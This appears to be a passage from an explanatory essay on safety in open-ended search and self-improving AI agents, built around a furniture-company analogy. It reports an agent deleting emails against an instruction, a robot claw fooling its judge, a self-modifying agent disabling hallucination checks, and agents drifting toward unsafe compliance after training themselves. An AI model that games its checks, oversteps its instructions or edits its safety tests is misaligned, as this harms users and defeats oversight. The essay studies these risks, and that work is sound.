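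The publisher can put off two-stage selection, because it more than tripled the number of tokens used in Yang and Shi's experiment and there is no evidence yet that it works for stories. The publisher could try it during one of the regular checks by drawing 30 of the 60 stories from each method, without telling the readers which is which. With so few stories, only a large difference between the methods would show.

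## From acceptable artworks to safe open-ended agents

Suppose the furniture company is pleased with its chairs and now uses the search to write programs that run the saws, order timber and pay suppliers. The loop is the same, with a novelty score, an archive and a judge trained on people's ratings. But a bad program, unlike a bad picture of a chair, can injure someone.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the general problem as a tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, so progress is fast, but someone may publish a better way to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides who studies what and who hears about it, which could greatly slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations about how to balance creativity and control. The right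 balance depends largely on how much damage a mistake would do, and mistakes that cause harm are harder to catch and undo than mistakes that produce something people dislike.

### One failure can be enough

If 5% of the chairs in the shop are ugly, the company loses some sales. Now suppose each new saw program has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of burning down the factory. The chance of at least one fire after n programs is

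$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

The total risk is 10% after 100 programs, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. An open-ended search has no last program, so any constant risk per program eventually adds up to a near certainty. To keep the total risk below 1% forever, the company would need the risk per program to keep falling, for example to 0.6%/k² for the k-th program. The hundredth program would then need a risk below one in a million.

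Testing can't establish that. To be 95% confident of such a low risk, the company would need about three million trials without a fire, and any of those trials could start one. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term selective discovery for finding good candidates without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a benchmark, they suggest giving a quality-diversity search two lists of cells. The search has to find excellent solutions for the first list without ever finding a high-scoring one for the second.

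A simulator lets the search make mistakes safely. In 2020, running an open-ended search in the real world was too expensive, so Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term risks to come from programs that behave well in a simulator and badly in reality. Software agents have changed this, since they can act on real files and accounts about as cheaply as on simulated ones.

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent, OpenClaw, that began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask first, but it lost this instruction when it condensed its working memory, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The agent was not running an open-ended search, so the case shows only that an agent with access to a user's email can do damage that new ratings would not undo.

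### Sharp limits

Similar chairs tend to get similar ratings. If ratings never change by more than 2 points per unit of distance, a new chair 0.5 units from one rated 7 must rate at least 6. The search can therefore expand in small steps, with people rating each new chair before the search goes further. Sheth and colleagues suggest a similar approach to safety, exploring only within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe.

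This doesn't work if harm starts suddenly. Suppose a saw blade is safe at 3,000 turns a minute and shatters at 3,100. Programs that ran it at 2,700, 2,800 and 2,900 each cut faster than the last and hurt nobody. A judge that learned from these results would predict that 3,100 is better still.

The contrast with taste has exceptions. One offensive symbol can ruin a chair that people would otherwise like, and some harms, such as noise, increase gradually. Engineers can often turn a sharp limit into a gradual warning by measuring the cause of a failure. Vibration in the blade may rise well before the blade breaks, so the company should put a sensor on the saw rather than rely on the judge. But this helps only with dangers that someone has thought to measure.

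### Damage that appears later

A judge usually sees a product before its effects. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller to stabilize the gas in a tokamak, a fusion machine that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnetic coils. The controller succeeded, but it used coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists who ran the tokamak asked the researchers not to use this method again. The researchers then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

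The reward measured stability, so the strain did not affect it. The physicists noticed the problem because they knew the machine well. An open-ended search is supposed to produce things nobody has experience with, so experts may be less likely to catch such problems in them.

Other effects appear only after a product is released into its surroundings. Ecoffet and colleagues recall that an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and that cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the intended problem. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but they could see tameness in each fox and select for it directly. Inspecting a single toad would not have revealed how thousands of them would affect Australia. These are only analogies, but they suggest that a judge will be better at spotting faults in a product than at predicting its effects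 on the world.

### Safe steps in an unsafe direction

Programs that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a company has one tool that reads suppliers' emails, another that updates their bank details and a third that makes payments. If the company connects them, a stranger could redirect its payments by sending an email. An archive of 500 tools contains 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three, so the company can't have people check every combination. Hughes and colleagues warn that making each part of a system safe may not make the whole safe.

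Sheth and colleagues are concerned with how a system changes over time. Let h(A) be the harm that a product A does, and let M_t be what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

The product is acceptable if this does not exceed a threshold ε. Sheth and colleagues argue that no single test can certify the system, because products that pass today may not represent the risks of later ones. They also argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, because the definition they adopt from Hughes and colleagues requires continual novelty.

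The definition implies unpredictability but not danger. A program that draws increasingly strange wallpaper could satisfy the definition without its risk ever exceeding ε. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when they say that alignment with human values requires assumptions beyond novelty and learnability.

Their formula for a failed safety certificate also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the estimated harm stays low while the true harm is high. In the formula, an observer at time t already estimates that a later product will exceed ε, and so has a warning. Still, they are right that a test of familiar products is weak evidence about very different ones.

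One of their proposals is a budget for how much each product may differ from the last. This gives people time to study each change, but it doesn't limit the total change, and neither does aiming for moderate novelty.

They also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't prove this, and it is too strong as a general rule. A faster program for checking proofs could speed up a search without making it less safe or less novel. The claim is more plausible for a company that already uses all its checking capacity. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the triangle, is that art and games can tolerate more exploration with weaker guarantees, while robotics and medicine need more caution because failures may be severe or irreversible.

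### Approving what nobody understands

People can tell whether they like a chair without knowing how the generator works. They may also approve a program because its results look good, without understanding what else it does. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot claw that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the object.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that its safety depends centrally on human understanding, because people must at least partly understand a system's discoveries to supervise it. They add that if a system's products became too complex for people to understand, the system would no longer be learnable for them and so would not count as open-ended. If so, safety and open-endedness would have much the same requirement, that people can understand what the system produces.

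Their formal definition doesn't guarantee this. One of the invented error formulas showed that a system can meet the definition even if people who have seen every earlier product find each new one harder to predict than the last. A company that wants informed supervision would have to limit the prediction error directly, by holding back each new kind of program until people can predict what it will do.

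Hughes and colleagues suggest favouring systems designed to teach people about their discoveries, and say a good system should alert its users to unexpected, important results. But they regard steering such a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

A system can sometimes be safe even if people don't fully understand it. Nobody can explain every move of the best chess programs, but these programs are safe because all they do is play chess. Safety is harder when a system has wide powers and also develops new ways of thinking. A new skill, such as cutting a particular joint, fits into what the system already does, so people can inspect it or restrict its use. A new way of thinking could change how the system uses all its skills, including those that people approved long ago.

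A new way of thinking could also be difficult to restrict, because if people block it in one part of the system, it may develop again in another. People often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation, which fails if they don't share the others' way of thinking. No experiment here tests how often this happens, but it points to a limit on learned judges, because the people whose ratings train a judge may not yet have the ideas needed to evaluate what the search will find.

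### Agents with aims of their own

A search may also produce agents that learn and pursue aims of their own. Ecoffet and colleagues separate what the designer wants (the ideal objective) from what the search rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). The reward in an ordinary search usually translates what the designer wants directly, while in an open-ended search it is more of a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy.

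Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is human evolution. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but people want food, sex and much else, and they use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that most of what people value, including justice and creativity, depends on people's freedom to pursue more than reproduction. Agents that go beyond what the search rewards may therefore be desirable, whereas much work on AI safety tries to keep agents' aims close to what designers specify.

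People approve of where human evolution led because they judge it by human values, which evolution helped to produce. The company has no comparable reason to expect that a purchasing agent's new aims would match the company's, so the example is less reassuring than it sounds.

### What feedback and better models can fix

In the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues expected any judge of what is interesting to fail eventually if a search optimised against it. They proposed updating the judge with new human ratings as often as necessary, but did not test this.

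The plan is sensible for matters of taste, because people can often recognise a dull task and a mistake wastes only some practice time. Feedback is much less useful against harm that people can't see or can't reverse. Ratings of interest also don't measure safety, since a program that finds a way around the company's payment limits might be very interesting.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that language models have not cured the tendency to exploit rewards and can "supercharge" it. This is despite their training on a great deal of text about what people want, which might be expected to help them interpret a designer's intent. In the game *NetHack*, for example, an agent rewarded according to a language model's judgements of progress reached its goal in 40% of attempts, but did so by eating a mould that made it hallucinate the character it was supposed to find. Earlier methods had not found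 this trick.

Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show whether exploitation has become more common. It does show that a search using a model that has learned what people want can still fail to produce it. Dharna and colleagues are more optimistic about science, where researchers can check surprising results by proof, experiment and replication. But a working recipe for a new poison would pass these checks, because they only establish whether a discovery is real.

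### Programs that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their search starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. In each round, it does the following:

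1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the agent study its own test results, propose an improvement and edit its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of standard software problems, up from 20% for the original. Versions of the search without the archive, or without self-improving agents, did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so an agent's score is an imperfect guide to its descendants' scores, and the same is presumably true of safety.

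The fourth step is a minimal criterion that doesn't include safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something important, the process could amplify the problem over generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, recorded every change and did not let agents alter the rules for managing the archive. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour. But even if they would have recognised every harmful agent, finding none among 80 would be compatible with a true rate of harmful agents of almost 4%, assuming the agents were independent.

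In a separate experiment, they used the search to reduce hallucinations, which are things the language model makes up. One agent disabled the markers that the program used to detect them. Agents interfered in this way more often when the checking functions were not hidden from them. The agent exploited a check in a system that edits itself, but the experiment was small and contained, and it caused no outside harm. Hiding the check is a weak defence for a long search, because a later agent may find it or learn its effects from the scores.

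Newer systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that guides its search by how well whole families of agents perform. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but also lets the system rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. A company using this design would need to keep its safety checks where the system can't edit them.

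An agent can become less safe without rewriting its code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that updated their own models, memories or tools with no attacker involved. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the agents became less likely to refuse unsafe requests after training themselves, and unsafe habits stored in memory could override their original restrictions. These results are direct evidence of drift in agents that act. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that training can select for misaligned behaviour if it earns reward.

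Deleting a bad memory or tool may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it to make others. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues for tracing each influence through all the changes it leads to. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a system that records where memories came from and what depends on them, so it can correct selectively. The company could keep similar records for its programs, so that if it found a fault in one, it could withdraw every program derived from it.

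### What the evidence on taste supports

Some results about chairs, pictures and stories apply to agents because they depend only on arithmetic, or on weaknesses of learned judges that also appear in other settings. Others depend on what people like, so they are only analogies for agents.

| Result | Does it apply to harmful actions? |
|---|---|
| Liking rises and then falls with novelty | No. A familiar program can be dangerous and a very unusual one harmless. |
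| When good candidates are rare, more of the accepted ones are bad | Yes, because this follows from the error rates. |
| Searches exploit a judge's errors | Yes. It also happened with mathematics answers and self-modifying agents. |
| Picking at random from the top 10% of a trusted source makes expected harm at most ten times higher | Yes, for one round. Repeated rounds can remove the protection. |
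| New human ratings reveal exploitation | Only if people can see the harm and the company can survive it. |
| Long searches often settle on a few familiar forms | Only by analogy. |

The last row gives little reason to expect that agents left to themselves would settle into bland behaviour. The image loops always ended in bland pictures such as lighthouses, but they had no goal, and their pictures resembled common training images, most of which are harmless. An agent that earns reward can settle on whatever behaviour earns the most, as the models in the grid experiment did when they kept crossing the forbidden square.
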